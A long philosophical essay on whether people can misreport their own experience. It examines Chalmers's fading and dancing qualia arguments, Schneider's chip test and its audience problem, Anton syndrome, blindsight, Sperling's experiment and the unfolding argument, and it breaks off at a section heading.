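In 1995 Chalmers thought that the dancing qualia argument was the stronger one, even against absent qualia. If silicon removed experience gradually, the surgeon could find two people in the row whose brains differed by only a tenth but whose colours differed noticeably in strength. Switching between their circuits would make a person's colours go from vivid to faint and back. He thought that some opponents might accept a half-silicon spectator whose colours had faded, but that dancing colours were "an order of magnitude more difficult to accept", because the change is so sudden and striking.

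Mogensen reports that Chalmers has since changed his mind and now considers the fading argument the stronger of the two. Mogensen cites a footnote in Chalmers's 2010 book *The Character of Consciousness* but does not give Chalmers's reasons. One good reason to prefer the fading argument is that its spectator is wrong about what he is experiencing now, so his mistake doesn't depend on memory or on whether he is still the same person. The half-apple version of the dancing argument also avoids the problem with memory, but only if colour experience depends on a small area on each side of the brain.

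The dancing argument also assumes that the subject stays conscious. If a flip removed his experience entirely, no one would be there to notice, a point Mogensen makes about gaps in ordinary consciousness. On Mogensen's account of neural replacement, switching a tenth of the brain back and forth could change only how definite it is that the person is having the experience, so the colours would not alternate between vivid and faint.

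### Switching back and asking

One could leave the subject on the silicon circuit for a while, switch him back and ask what it was like. Because he would be using his own neurons again, it might seem that he could give an honest account of what he had been through.

But he has to rely on memory, and the silicon circuit leaves him with the same memories that the neural circuit would have. Suppose he uses the neural circuit on Monday, the silicon circuit on Tuesday and the neural circuit again on Wednesday, and looks at the same apple each day. On Wednesday, his memory traces from Tuesday lead him to tell the doctor that Tuesday's apple was red.

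Some of the traces might be in the swapped region itself. If so, the neural circuit has to match the silicon one before the surgeon reconnects it. In Chalmers's main version this happens automatically, because both circuits receive signals the whole time, so the idle neurons store whatever the chips store. If the idle circuit has been cut off completely, the surgeon has to update it. Otherwise the subject might seem to have forgotten Tuesday only because the circuits no longer matched.

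If van Heuveln and colleagues are right about recollection, his memories would also change colour with the switch. Suppose that silicon really does turn red into blue:

| Day | Circuit in use | How the apple looks | How he remembers the previous day's apple | What he says |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Neural | Red | Red | "It's red, the same as yesterday" |
| Tuesday | Silicon | Blue | Blue | "It's red, the same as yesterday" |
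| Wednesday | Neural | Red | Red | "It's red, the same as yesterday" |

On Wednesday he has a vivid memory of a red apple on Tuesday, although he never saw one that day. He is sincere, and more careful questions would only lead him to describe the same false memory in more detail. If recollection works differently, he might remember the apple in some other way, but he would still say it was red, because the memory traces and the brain that retrieves them are in the same states as they would have been without the silicon.

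A diary wouldn't help either. Tuesday's entry describes a red apple because the preserved signals guided his hand as well as his speech. The doctor could flip the switch on randomly chosen days without telling him, then ask him later to guess which days he had spent on silicon. Over many days, he would be right about half the time whether or not silicon changed his experience.

Asking people afterwards works much better for ordinary, temporary losses of sight. Someone who goes blind for an hour during a migraine can describe it the next day, because her brain received different signals and stored different memories. Even in ordinary cases the method has limits, since a patient who remembers nothing of an operation may have been unconscious or may have been awake and formed no memories. With an exact silicon copy, the subject has a complete set of memories of Tuesday, and they would be the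 same whether he saw red, blue or nothing.

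## Schneider's chip test, which asks the patient after each replacement

In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider proposes testing whether silicon can support experience by replacing small parts of a living person's brain with chips and asking him what has changed. She calls this the chip test and pairs it with a set of questions for AI systems. Chalmers saw no point in performing his own replacement experiment, because he knew what he would say. Schneider has a real operation in mind, and she thinks the patient might well say that something is missing.

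### How the test works

While the patient is awake, a surgeon replaces one small part of his brain with a chip, and the patient then introspects. If he reports that everything seems as vivid as before, the surgeon goes on to the next part. If he reports that some of his experience seems to have gone, the surgeon stops. The chips pass if the surgeon can replace the whole brain without the patient noticing a loss. Udell and Schwitzgebel also describe a reversible version, in which the surgeon temporarily suppresses activity in one region and a chip does that region's work.

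Schneider (2016), in a reply on Schwitzgebel's blog *The Splintered Mind*, imagines a customer in 2045 who wants to upgrade an ageing brain. She writes that he would probably notice if a chip took away part of his visual field. In a video about her book, she adds that neuroscientists would also check him for strange deficits like those Oliver Sacks described.

Chips might make the customer think faster and live longer, but he would gain nothing if he no longer experienced anything. In *How Philosophy of Mind can Shape the Future*, Schneider and Mandik describe a cautious policy of refusing such upgrades until someone has confirmed that experience survives them. The alternative, which Mandik calls metaphysical daring, is to bet that it does. Daring people might come to outnumber cautious ones because they would be more willing to copy themselves as digital backups, but that wouldn't show that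 their experience had survived.

The surgeon works in small steps because theories of consciousness differ on how much of the brain an experience needs. Udell and Schwitzgebel explain that each chip has to be smaller than the smallest region that is crucial according to any theory under consideration. That way, no single replacement should wipe out the patient's mind, and if he loses something, he will still be clear-headed enough to report it.

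But small steps also make losses easier to miss. Suppose the surgeon replaces the visual areas in 200 steps, and each step removes 0.5% of the original vividness of the patient's sight. If he can notice only a change of 2% or more, he could sincerely report no change 200 times and end up with no visual experience. He could compare each stage with how things looked before the first operation, but he would have to rely on his memory.

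According to Schneider, a pass would show only that the kind of chip the surgeon used can support experience in the right setting. A machine built from such chips might still lack something else that experience requires, such as working memory or attention. *How to Catch an AI Zombie* (2020), a chapter by Schneider, likewise claims only that a patient's continued reports of experience could be a reason to believe that some machines could be conscious.

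### Her doubts about silicon

Schneider's doubts come partly from chemistry. Carbon and silicon behave differently, with large effects on which molecules can form and therefore on life. She argues that the difference might also affect whether a system has experience, even if silicon processes information better than neurons do. This is a reason to keep an open mind, but it doesn't make a loss of experience likely. Chemistry determines whether a muscle is alive, but an electric motor can lift the same weight. We don't know whether experience depends on chemistry, as life does, or only on function, as lifting a weight does.

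She also points out that people do many complicated things without experiencing how they do them. A practised driver handles a car with little conscious thought, and people see the shapes of objects without experiencing how the visual system computes them from a flat pattern of light. Perhaps all the processing in a silicon brain would happen without experience. The patient would then be what philosophers call a zombie, someone who behaves like a conscious person but experiences nothing.

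These examples show that sophisticated processing can occur without experience, but not that the same processing could occur with experience in one material and without it in another. A driver's unconscious processing is probably organised differently from the driver's conscious processing, so a functionalist can explain the examples without mentioning material.

### Imperfect chips and sham chips

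Schneider, unlike Chalmers, expects her chips to fall short of neurons at the smallest scale. In *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* (2025), Schwitzgebel gives nitric oxide as an example of what they might leave out. It spreads through brain tissue and affects how neurons work, and engineers probably couldn't reproduce all its effects without reproducing the chemistry. A chip might still match a larger unit, such as a small column of neurons, closely enough for the rest of the brain to work normally.

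Schneider doesn't treat a single failure as decisive, since the engineers might have made a bad chip or connected it badly. But if they tried for ten years and patients always reported deficits, she would count that as strong evidence that machines made from such chips are not conscious.

Schneider sets aside what she calls sham chips, which are designed to make patients believe they still have experiences they have lost. She thinks these would take a lot of extra work to build, and that the public would probably know about them. She jokes that only a "zombie dictatorship" would use them in secret.

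Schwitzgebel replied that he wasn't sure a sham chip would be harder to make than a genuine one. He has a good point, because engineers can measure the signals a chip sends, but nobody knows how to measure whether it supports experience. Engineers aiming for the right signals would follow the same specification whether the chip turned out to be genuine or a sham.

### The audience problem

Udell and Schwitzgebel argue that the test has an audience problem, because anyone worried enough about silicon to want the test should also doubt its result. They call the patient r0 before the operation, r1 after the first replacement, and so on up to rn, whose brain is entirely silicon.

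Suppose rn, the patient whose whole brain has been replaced, says, "I've just checked, and I'm as conscious as ever." Someone who doubts that silicon can support experience won't accept this report. If she did, she wouldn't need the chip test, because the surgeon could replace the whole brain at once and ask the patient afterwards. Both procedures produce the same rn. She can learn more from the gradual one only if she has a reason to trust the intermediate patients that doesn't apply to rn.

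The obvious reason is that they still have living tissue. Schneider trusts a patient after a single replacement, when nearly all of his brain is unchanged. But the last patient before rn has only one living part left, and it would be odd to trust him completely and rn not at all. The doubter needs to trust the patient at the stage when the loss would occur, but she doesn't know which stage that is. Udell and Schwitzgebel see no good reason to assume that the loss would come early, when the patient is still much like r0. Even if it did, introspection might not detect it.

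One might hope to solve the problem with a better theory of introspection. Udell and Schwitzgebel consider people who think introspection can be wrong and people who think it can't, and they find that neither group has a use for the test:

| | Doubts that silicon supports experience | Already thinks silicon supports experience |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks introspection can't be wrong | Doubts that the partly replaced patient is really introspecting | Doesn't need the test |
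| Thinks introspection can be wrong | Doubts that the partly replaced patient is introspecting accurately | Doesn't need the test |

The upper left box may seem surprising, because infallible introspection doesn't help the test even though it sounds like just what the test requires. Someone who thinks introspection can't be wrong has to explain how rn could claim to be conscious if he isn't. She will say that rn isn't introspecting, and that some other process is producing his words. But the same process might be producing the words of the patients shortly before rn, and nobody can tell from the words whether it is.

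If she thinks introspection can be wrong, she can allow that rn introspects and gets the wrong answer. But then a patient with a partly silicon brain could make the same mistake. Replacing the brain slowly doesn't protect him from it, and Udell and Schwitzgebel point out that people sometimes fall into an error more easily when it happens gradually.

### Thirst and a silicon chip

Schneider could object that a patient with one chip isn't like rn, because the patient introspects with living tissue. Schwitzgebel considered this in a comment under her reply. He noted that she was imagining a patient whose brain is still mostly living and who notices, at that moment, that part of his experience has vanished. Schwitzgebel granted that noticing this might not depend on memory, but he suspected that the same problem would arise anyway.

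His model of an introspection module that checks for thirst shows why. The module is living tissue and works perfectly, but it relies on signals from region B, which normally hosts the feeling. A good chip in B's place sends the module the same signals.

In the model, a chip that is only roughly accurate can leave the patient's report unchanged. Suppose that when he is this thirsty, B normally sends the module a signal of strength 70, and the module registers only changes of more than 5. If a chip sends 68, he says that he is just as thirsty, but if it sends 40, he says that his thirst has faded. He would say the same things whether or not the chips hosted a feeling of thirst, because the module receives only the signals.

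The patient's report therefore shows how well the chip does B's job. Unless doing that job well is enough for feeling thirst, the report doesn't show whether he still feels it. The doubter wants to find out whether doing the job well is enough.

Udell and Schwitzgebel also consider what happens if the surgeon replaces the introspection module. If introspection has to be a conscious process and silicon can't support experience, the patient may no longer be introspecting, though he will keep answering.

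### From Schneider's patient to Joe

Schwitzgebel (2022) applies the audience problem to Joe, Chalmers's half-silicon spectator, who reports vivid colours. Anyone who needs Chalmers's argument already suspects that Robot, the all-silicon spectator, is wrong when it says it sees bright red, and so needs a reason to think Joe would be right.

In 2024 Schwitzgebel put the point more precisely in another post with the same title, *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*. He picks two people, I and J, who are close together in the row between Chalmers and Robot. Person J has enough chips that if Robot has no experience, J presumably has none either. Person I has slightly fewer chips and may have a little experience left. The doubter distrusts J for the same reason she distrusts Robot. But since I is very similar to J, she has little reason to be confident that I is right.

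She could start from Chalmers, whose reports she trusts, and extend her trust down the row, or start from Robot and extend her distrust up it. Schwitzgebel sees no way to tell which approach is better or how far to take it. Chalmers's argument works only if her trust extends at least as far as the people whose experience is fading.

Chalmers can answer that I, unlike J, would be a conscious person, so an error by I would be stranger. But this gives the doubter little reason to think that I is right, because the signals that lead to his judgement are the same as J's, and having a little experience left doesn't change them. Schwitzgebel approvingly quotes Block's remark that familiar cases provide "no precedent for such massive unreliability", but the doubter can reply that no familiar case involves a half-silicon brain either.

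The objection damages Schneider's test more than Chalmers's argument, which doesn't use Joe's words as evidence. That argument can still persuade a reader who finds Joe's error much stranger than the idea that silicon supports experience. The chip test's only evidence is the patient's report and the neuroscientists' checks, and a good chip would produce the same results in both whether or not it supported experience.

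The audience problem isn't an argument that silicon brains lack experience. Schwitzgebel is inclined to agree with Chalmers about them, but for a different reason that doesn't depend on what anyone says after an operation. He and Jeremy Pober argue that if the universe contains many species that behave in sophisticated ways, it would be a suspicious coincidence for humans to be among the few made of the right material for consciousness.

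### When the result is open

Schneider can reply that her critics have made her experiment too much like Chalmers's. If the chips aren't exact copies, nobody knows in advance what the patient will say, so his report could be evidence. She is right, but the report is evidence only if it is more likely on one hypothesis than on the other.

Suppose a doctor starts out 50% confident that silicon can support experience. Most early chips will be bad, so she gives a new design only a 10% chance of passing even if silicon can support experience. If it can't, she gives the design a 5% chance, because she suspects that whatever silicon lacks also helps neurons send the right signals. If the designs fail or succeed independently of one another, her confidence should change as follows:

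| Result | Confidence that silicon can support experience |
|---|---|
| One design passes | about 67% |
| One design fails | about 49% |
| Ten designs fail and none passes | about 37% |
| Fifty designs fail and none passes | about 6% |

These figures support what Schneider says about failure. One failed chip barely changes the doctor's confidence, but a long record of failures changes it a lot. That record would be weaker evidence if all fifty designs shared a flaw, such as a poor method of connecting chips to living cells.

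Suppose another doctor, the kind of person Schneider most wants to reach, thinks silicon could do the brain's processing just as well without supporting experience. She gives each design a 10% chance of passing on both hypotheses. Every likelihood ratio is then 1, so she stays at 50% whatever the results, even after fifty failures. The test can change the first doctor's mind only because the first doctor already believed that a chip without experience would be less likely to send the right signals.

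### "Something is missing"

A report of loss seems more informative than a report that all is well, because a patient with a perfect chip would never report a loss. If a patient says that the left half of his visual field is missing, something has almost certainly gone wrong, but it could be any of several things.

If a patient reports losing part of her vision after a replacement, the chip may be processing visual information badly. A stroke patient can lose half of her visual field even though all her remaining brain tissue is alive, so such a loss doesn't show that silicon can't support experience. The chip might also support a normal visual experience but fail to send the right signals to the regions that produce judgements and reports. This is possible only if an experience can exist in one part of the brain when the rest has no access to it, as Lamme's theory allows.

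A reader of Schneider's reply suggested another possibility, that a chip might support an experience that doesn't belong to the patient. Suppose the surgeon replaced part of the patient's brain with tissue from a friend's brain, and the patient reported a loss. Nobody would conclude that the friend's tissue couldn't support experience, because it might support an experience that wasn't the patient's. Schwitzgebel agreed that the test couldn't rule this out, but he didn't think this defeated Schneider's purpose.

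Finally, silicon may be unable to support experience, but this alone wouldn't make the patient complain. If physical causes determine what he says, some signal in his brain must differ from what it would have been before the operation. If the engineers found the difference, they could try to correct it.

Suppose a patient says colours look dull because his chip doesn't release nitric oxide. The engineers adjust the chip's other signals to make up for this, and he says the colours are back. He is right if experience depends only on those signals, but if it depends on the chemistry of living cells, the colours are still missing and he has lost his only sign of this.

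Schneider's ten years of trying are less reassuring than they sound, because the engineers are selecting chips that prevent complaints. Each time a patient complains, they discard or improve the design, and they stop when a patient says that nothing is missing. If silicon can't support experience, this process could eventually produce a chip that works just like a sham, even though everyone involved was honest.

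If patients kept complaining however closely the engineers matched the chips' signals to those of the original neurons, the engineers might have missed a difference too small for their instruments to detect. If they could rule that out, the complaints would be evidence that experience affects the brain in some way that ordinary physical causes don't explain. Few people on either side of this debate expect such a result.

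### "Nothing is missing"

If the patient says that nothing is missing, he has shown that the chip works well enough for him to see, think and speak as before. This matters a great deal to a patient who wants to keep his sight, but it doesn't change the second doctor's estimate.

Udell and Schwitzgebel allow the test a more modest use. Some people think experience depends on organisation at a scale between single neurons and outward behaviour. Supporters of integrated information theory, which links experience to how a system's parts affect one another, may be among them. They could worry that a machine that copied a whole brain at once would behave correctly but pass information only from input to output, without the brain's internal loops. This might be hard to detect from outside. In a gradual replacement, each chip has to work with the living tissue around it, so the procedure might reveal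 a chip with the wrong organisation.

For people who think the right organisation is enough for consciousness, a pass would be evidence that the chips preserved that organisation. They would still need their theory to conclude that the patient was conscious. Udell and Schwitzgebel expect few theorists to have doubts that gradual replacement can settle but copying the whole brain at once can't.

Schneider and Schwitzgebel have since worked together on the wider problem of testing for consciousness. Daily Nous' *AI Development and Consciousness* describes a 2025 white paper they wrote with David Sahner and Mark Bailey. The four call for a set of tests that don't assume any one theory of consciousness is correct, and they say no single test is likely to suit every kind of AI system. They also warn that humans may be a misleading guide to consciousness in machines. This limits the chip test too,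 since the chip is tested inside a human brain, with human memory and attention already in place.

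## Real cases in which people misreport what they see

Chalmers finds it hard to believe that Joe, the half-silicon spectator, could think clearly and still be badly wrong about his own experience. But some real people seem to be badly wrong about what they see. People with Anton syndrome, for example, are blind because of brain damage but say that they can see.

### A blind man and a pair of scissors

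Ferreira, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke*, describe a 61-year-old man who went to hospital with a headache and vomiting. The back of the left side of his brain was already damaged, and a bleed about 6.5 centimetres across had now damaged the back of the right side. Each side handles half of the visual field, so the two injuries could leave him blind. He couldn't identify objects by looking at them, though he recognised them by touch, and he didn't blink when something moved suddenly towards his eyes. His pupils still responded to light, which suggested that the fault was in his brain, not his eyes.

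He got worse the next day, and surgeons removed part of the clot. On his fifth day in hospital he could give his name, the month and the name of the hospital, and follow simple commands. He said he could see, but he still didn't blink at threats or look towards the examiner. When a doctor showed him a pair of scissors, he said he saw a white coat. Another time he misnamed a watch, and when someone corrected him he insisted that he had named it correctly. After about a month he could recognise objects close to his face, and he admitted that his vision was poor.

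Ferreira and colleagues admit that they couldn't rule out delirium or the effects of medication, so the man may have been more confused than his answers about the date suggest. In 1995, Georg Goldenberg and colleagues questioned another patient, H.S., much more closely. Macpherson's *A Disjunctive Theory of Introspection* (2010) reprints parts of the conversation. The doctor hid his face behind a black fan and asked H.S. whether she could see his eyes. She said that she could, and that his face was tanned. He then opened and shut a pair of scissors, and she guessed what they were, probably from the sound. When he silently hid them under the table, she described the handles at the top and the blades below, and said she was seeing them.

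### Imagery or no experience at all

These patients are wrong about whether they can see what is in front of them. They may also be wrong about their own experience, depending on what happens when they give these descriptions.

The usual explanation is that H.S. has some kind of visual experience, perhaps like imagining a face, and mistakes it for sight. A separate fault in her reasoning stops her from giving up this belief despite the evidence against it. If this is correct, she is wrong to say that she sees the doctor's face but right to say that she is having a visual experience.

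Macpherson thinks it more likely that H.S. has no visual experience. On this view, H.S. lacks visual information and instead bases her answers on what she knows, hears and expects. Psychologists call this confabulation, and it involves no intent to deceive. H.S. would then be wrong about her experience as well as her eyesight.

Macpherson compares Anton syndrome with Charles Bonnet syndrome, in which blind people have visual hallucinations, often vivid ones. In one study she cites, 49 patients (82%) always knew immediately that their hallucinations were unreal. Having visual experiences therefore isn't enough to make a blind person believe that she can see. People with Anton syndrome often describe their supposed experiences as vague or blurry, which makes it even harder to explain their belief by hallucinations alone. But the usual explanation of Anton syndrome also includes a fault in reasoning.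 People with Charles Bonnet syndrome are otherwise normal, so that fault could account for the difference.

She also points out that H.S. changed her descriptions in response to sounds and leading questions. If H.S.'s experiences had changed too, so that hair appeared on the doctor's head when someone mentioned it, H.S. should have found this disturbing. This is a good argument that H.S. wasn't having experiences that resemble ordinary sight, but it is a weaker argument that she wasn't having imagery, because anyone who hears that a stranger is bald can picture him bald without alarm.

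H.S. insisted that her sensations were visual. She agreed that they were unlike normal sight but wouldn't accept that they were only mental images. Her insistence can't settle the dispute, because the dispute is about whether to trust her on this subject. The same problem arises with A.M., a blind man described in *Facial blindsight*, who heard someone nearby and said that the person was wearing red clothes and a green hat. He may have pictured the clothes or produced the description without picturing anything. People with Anton syndrome are therefore clearly wrong about whether they can see, but it is less certain that they are wrong about their experience.

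### Blindsight

People with blindsight, by contrast, say they see nothing in part of their visual field. Yet when asked to guess, they can often detect or locate things there, and sometimes identify them. They have damage to the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive most of the signals from the eyes.

In a 2007 experiment, Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey asked G.Y., a man with blindsight, to say whether a pattern had appeared in the blind part of his visual field, and then to bet either a small or a large amount on his answer. He was right about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. But he bet the large amount on only about half of his correct answers. He would have expected to win more by always betting the large amount, so he didn't seem to know how well he was doing.

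Many researchers think that patients like G.Y. process visual information without experiencing it. If so, G.Y. is right when he says he sees nothing. The philosopher Ian Phillips disagrees. According to *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science* (Mckilliam, 2025), he thinks these patients have "degraded but nonetheless conscious vision" that they don't acknowledge. If Phillips is right, G.Y. is misreporting his experience. The bets don't decide between these views, because a man with a very faint impression that he didn't trust would also bet cautiously.

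The brain can register visual details that a person doesn't experience. In *The Border between Seeing and Thinking*, Block (2023) describes an experiment in which Shang He and Donald MacLeod used lasers to project stripes directly onto the retinas of healthy people. The stripes were so fine that they looked like plain grey. After people see a tilted pattern for a while, similar patterns look slightly rotated, and the invisible stripes caused this effect as strongly as visible ones did. This makes it easier to believe that G.Y. responds to patterns he doesn't experience, but it doesn't show that he does, because G.Y. can use the information to answer questions, and Phillips can treat that ability as a sign of weak experience.

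Mckilliam thinks that researchers studying blindsight are likely to trust either the patient's words or his performance, depending on which theory of consciousness they already prefer. Everyone agrees that the two conflict, but the conflict doesn't show whether the patient's words are wrong.

### Letters that people saw but couldn't name

In 1960 the psychologist George Sperling published an experiment that raises a similar question about healthy people. He showed them three rows of four letters for about a twentieth of a second. When he asked them to name all twelve letters, they could usually name only four or five, although they often said they had seen more.

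He then changed the task. Just after the letters disappeared, he played a high, medium or low tone to indicate which row to report. People could now name about three of the four letters in that row. They hadn't known in advance which row he would choose, so they must have had similar information about the other rows. That makes about nine of the twelve letters, about twice as many as they could name when he asked for them all. If he delayed the tone by a second, most of this advantage disappeared.

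In *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience* (2007), Block uses experiments like this to argue that experience "overflows" what people can think about and report. On his view, someone in Sperling's experiment briefly experiences all or nearly all of the letters as particular letters, but she can hold only about four in memory during the time it takes to name them. If he is right, her statement that she saw all the letters is roughly correct.

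Sid Kouider and his colleagues think people may be wrong when they say this. On their view, a person may see a few letters clearly and only fragments of the others. Because she knows she is looking at letters, she believes she saw them all in detail. When the tone directs her to a row, she can use the information that remains to work out which letters were in it.

Both sides can explain Sperling's scores, which show that the brain briefly keeps information about roughly nine letters. They disagree about whether this information was already part of a detailed experience before the tone. A person's report that she saw everything doesn't settle this either, because she would say so on both views.

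If Kouider and colleagues are right, healthy and attentive people can be wrong about their current experience, or at least about what it was like a moment ago. This would be some evidence against Chalmers's premise, but the mistake is much smaller than Joe's. It concerns the detail in a brief flash of letters, whereas Joe is wrong about the brightness of the uniforms, the noise and his headache for as long as he watches the game. Block's view implies that a healthy person can have an experience that she can't describe even when she tries, but it doesn't imply that people in the experiment make a mistake.

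### Visual experience at the back of the brain

How surprising these gaps are depends on where in the brain visual experience arises. According to the global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain shares it widely enough for speech, memory and planning to use it. Experience and the ability to report it should therefore normally occur together, because the same sharing provides both. Block says that on this theory a person becomes conscious of something no earlier than about 270 milliseconds after it appears.

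Signals from the eyes reach the primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain, and continue to higher visual areas, which then send signals back to the primary visual cortex. Victor Lamme thinks this local feedback can be enough for a visual experience, even if the information never reaches the parts of the brain that form judgements and control speech.

If he is right, an experience and a report about it depend on separate processes, and the reporting process can fail while the other works normally. This fits Block's interpretation of Sperling's experiment, since the feedback could produce an experience of all twelve letters even if only four or five reached the systems that control speech. It also fits Macpherson's account of H.S., because damage at the back of the brain could destroy the feedback and with it her visual experience, while other areas continued to produce judgements from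 sounds and expectations. In *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, Schwitzgebel (2010) draws a similar division between introspection, near the front of the brain, and visual experience, at the back.

Lamme's theory makes it easier to believe that Joe could be wrong, but it gives no particular reason to think that silicon would make him wrong. Chips that worked exactly like the neurons they replaced would send the same feedback signals. If the pattern of feedback is what matters, Joe sees bright red. To conclude that he doesn't, one has to assume that the feedback must occur in living tissue.

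Testing the theory is also difficult. Block suggests finding the brain activity that underlies experience in clear cases, when people are confident and there is no reason to doubt them, and then looking for the same activity when people can't report an experience. But people in the clear cases can report their experience, so researchers must work out which activity produces the experience and which only makes the report possible.

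On a higher-order theory, someone has a conscious experience when she represents herself as being in the corresponding mental state. *The Emperor's New Phenomenology?* argues that such a representation may sometimes be enough for an experience even when the ordinary visual state is missing. H.S. might then have a visual experience just because her brain represents her as having one, and her report of it would be correct. Whether she is wrong about her experience therefore depends partly on which theory of consciousness is true.

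### Whether the patients are irrational

Chalmers considered blindness denial when he introduced Joe. He accepts that these patients probably have no visual experience, but he thinks they are too different from Joe to count against his argument. The processes that form their beliefs have gone wrong, and in that condition, he says, "anything goes", so such a person might equally believe he is Napoleon. Joe reasons well and doesn't confabulate.

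Clinical evidence partly supports him, because losing one's sight isn't enough to cause Anton syndrome. *Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton Syndrome* describes a 57-year-old man who could perceive only light after damage to the back of both sides of his brain. He didn't deny his loss of sight at first, but he developed Anton syndrome after another stroke five years later. Presumably something besides his vision had stopped working. The man who misnamed a watch also refused to accept a correction, as one would expect if his reasoning was impaired.

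But "anything goes" exaggerates how disordered these patients are. H.S. heard a snipping sound and sensibly concluded that the doctor was holding scissors. Block points out that patients may deny one disability while complaining about others. He also describes people paralyzed on one side who say they are moving an arm when they can see that it is not moving. Their experience of the arm may be accurate even though their report is false. The evidence for this is indirect, because in the videos Block has watched, nobody asks the patients whether they experience the arm as moving.

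Block accepts that these patients are irrational in some ways. They fall over, for example, because they try to walk on a leg they don't know is paralysed. But he thinks a person could reason perfectly well and still be wrong about her experience, because the information she has about it is misleading.

Block mainly objects to Chalmers's claim that Joe has no "functional pathology", meaning that nothing in him is malfunctioning. An experience of pink normally leads a person to judge that she sees pink. If Joe's experience has faded, he sees pink but judges that he sees bright red. Block thinks this is a pathology, because Joe's introspection no longer gives him correct judgments about his experience.

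Chalmers can say that nothing in Joe's brain is malfunctioning, because every part does what the corresponding part of a healthy brain does. Block replies that this defines malfunction only by the brain's pattern of cause and effect and ignores what Joe experiences. Functionalists may find that definition natural, but the argument is supposed to persuade people who aren't functionalists. Anyone who uses it assumes that experience can't go wrong while functional organisation stays normal, which is the question under dispute.

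Chalmers could instead list the conditions that make introspection unreliable, such as distraction and self-deception, and point out that Joe has none of them. Block asks why Joe's condition isn't on the list. If silicon can't support experience, replacing neurons with silicon also makes introspection unreliable. Block thinks researchers can only complete the list by studying how experience leads to judgements, and that reflecting on familiar cases isn't enough.

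Block is right that the word "pathology" gives this argument little support, but Chalmers could use a more neutral test, under which a person is impaired only if others can identify a fault without first deciding what the person experiences. People with Anton syndrome are impaired by this standard because they misname objects and refuse correction, while Joe is not. This would restore the difference between them without assuming functionalism. Chalmers would still need evidence that people with no such fault, including people with chips in their brains, are always roughly right about their experience. Mogensen agrees with Block that the argument has a weakness here, though he finds Joe's case so bizarre that he wouldn't be surprised if someone repaired the argument.

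Ferreira and colleagues discuss an explanation of Anton syndrome that suggests how Joe could be wrong without reasoning badly. People normally realise they have lost their sight by noticing that they see less well than they expect to, for instance when they try to read a sign and fail. In Anton syndrome, the process that compares expected with actual performance may be faulty, or the person may fail to change their beliefs in response. Joe's comparison process works perfectly, but because he can still read every sign and catch every ball, it would detect no difference even if his experience had faded.

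Block also considers the objection that an error as large as Joe's has no precedent. He imagines texting himself that he has just run out of milk. The text is normally good evidence that he used to have some, but it would be misleading if the world had begun a moment ago with the text already on his phone. As far as anyone knows, nothing like that has ever happened, but this doesn't make it impossible. Chalmers can accept this, because he claims only that Joe's error is very improbable, and most people think the same of the world having just begun. The comparison helps Block only if there is some reason to take Joe's error more seriously than a world that began a moment ago. Block's reason is that he already thinks experience depends on biology.

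### How anyone finds out

Mckilliam proposes a general method for finding errors people make about their own experience. Researchers start by provisionally trusting what people say. They then look for abilities and bodily responses that usually accompany those reports and seem to have a common cause. When someone's words conflict with the other evidence, researchers ask what best explains the conflict.

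His main example is mental imagery. Most people can picture things to some extent, but people with aphantasia say that they can't. If someone imagines a green pattern and is then shown a green pattern in one eye and a red pattern in the other, she is more likely to see the green one first. Her pupils also respond to the brightness of things she imagines. In people who report no imagery, researchers found almost none of the first effect and no significant pupil response. If someone claims to have vivid mental images but shows none of the usual effects, and the researchers can't find a fault in their experiments, the best explanation may be that he is wrong about his own imagery.

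Doctors can show more directly that a patient with Anton syndrome is blind. A doctor could hold up either a spoon or a comb ten times, choosing at random each time, and ask the patient which it is. Someone who can see might have a 95% chance of getting all ten right, while someone who is blind and guessing has one chance in 1,024. A perfect score is therefore about 970 times as likely if the patient can see. If he gets several wrong, the doctor has good reason to doubt his claim that he can see, however confident he sounds.

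A patient whose visual cortex had been replaced with an exact silicon copy would never show this kind of conflict. He would do as well as before the operation with the spoon and the comb, and in Sperling's experiment, whether or not he still experienced anything.

Every serious error about experience that researchers have identified involves a lost ability or some measurement that conflicts with the person's words, because researchers have no other way of identifying such errors. If someone's experience differed from her reports without any change in function, they would count her reports as accurate. This limits how much support Chalmers could get from the identified cases for the view that such errors don't happen without a change in function.

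## Networks with the same outputs and different predicted experience

Scientists who study consciousness start from what people say they experience. In a binocular rivalry experiment, for example, a person looks at a picture of a cat with one eye and a picture of a house with the other. She sees only one picture at a time, and every few seconds the other takes its place. She presses a button at each switch, and the researchers look for brain activity that changes when her reports do. If a theory predicts that she is seeing the cat when she reports seeing the house, her report is evidence against the theory.

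This method assumes that reports are a good guide to experience, which they wouldn't be for a patient with a silicon visual cortex. Some theories of consciousness raise a similar problem without an imaginary operation. They hold that experience depends on how a system's parts affect one another, and engineers can build systems that produce the same outputs even though their parts interact quite differently.

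### A loop and a copy without one

We can connect a lamp to the earlier system of two components, A and B, so that the lamp lights whenever B is on. As before, A is on only if the signal is present and B was off at the previous tick, while B copies A's previous state. The system has a feedback loop because A and B affect each other.

An engineer can build a copy without the loop by giving each tick its own pair of components. At tick 3, for instance, A3 responds to the signal and to B2, while B3 copies A2, and the lamp shows the state of B3. Six ticks require twelve components. If everything starts off, the two systems respond to the same signal as follows:

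| Tick | Signal | A and B in the loop | Pair in the copy | Lamp in both systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On | On, off | A1 on, B1 off | Off |
| 2 | Off | Off, on | A2 off, B2 on | On |
| 3 | On | Off, off | A3 off, B3 off | Off |
| 4 | On | On, off | A4 on, B4 off | Off |
| 5 | On | On, on | A5 on, B5 on | On |
| 6 | Off | Off, on | A6 off, B6 on | On |

The lamps would also agree for any other signal, because each pair does what A and B do at the corresponding tick. But in the copy, A1 affects B2 and B2 affects A3, and no component affects an earlier one.

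The copy stops working after six ticks. To match the original for an hour at a thousand ticks a second, the engineer would need 7.2 million components. Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) call this kind of conversion unfolding in *The Unfolding Argument*. They cite mathematical results showing that a loop-free network can match the outputs of any network with loops as closely as one likes, though it usually needs many more neurons.

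### What integrated information theory predicts

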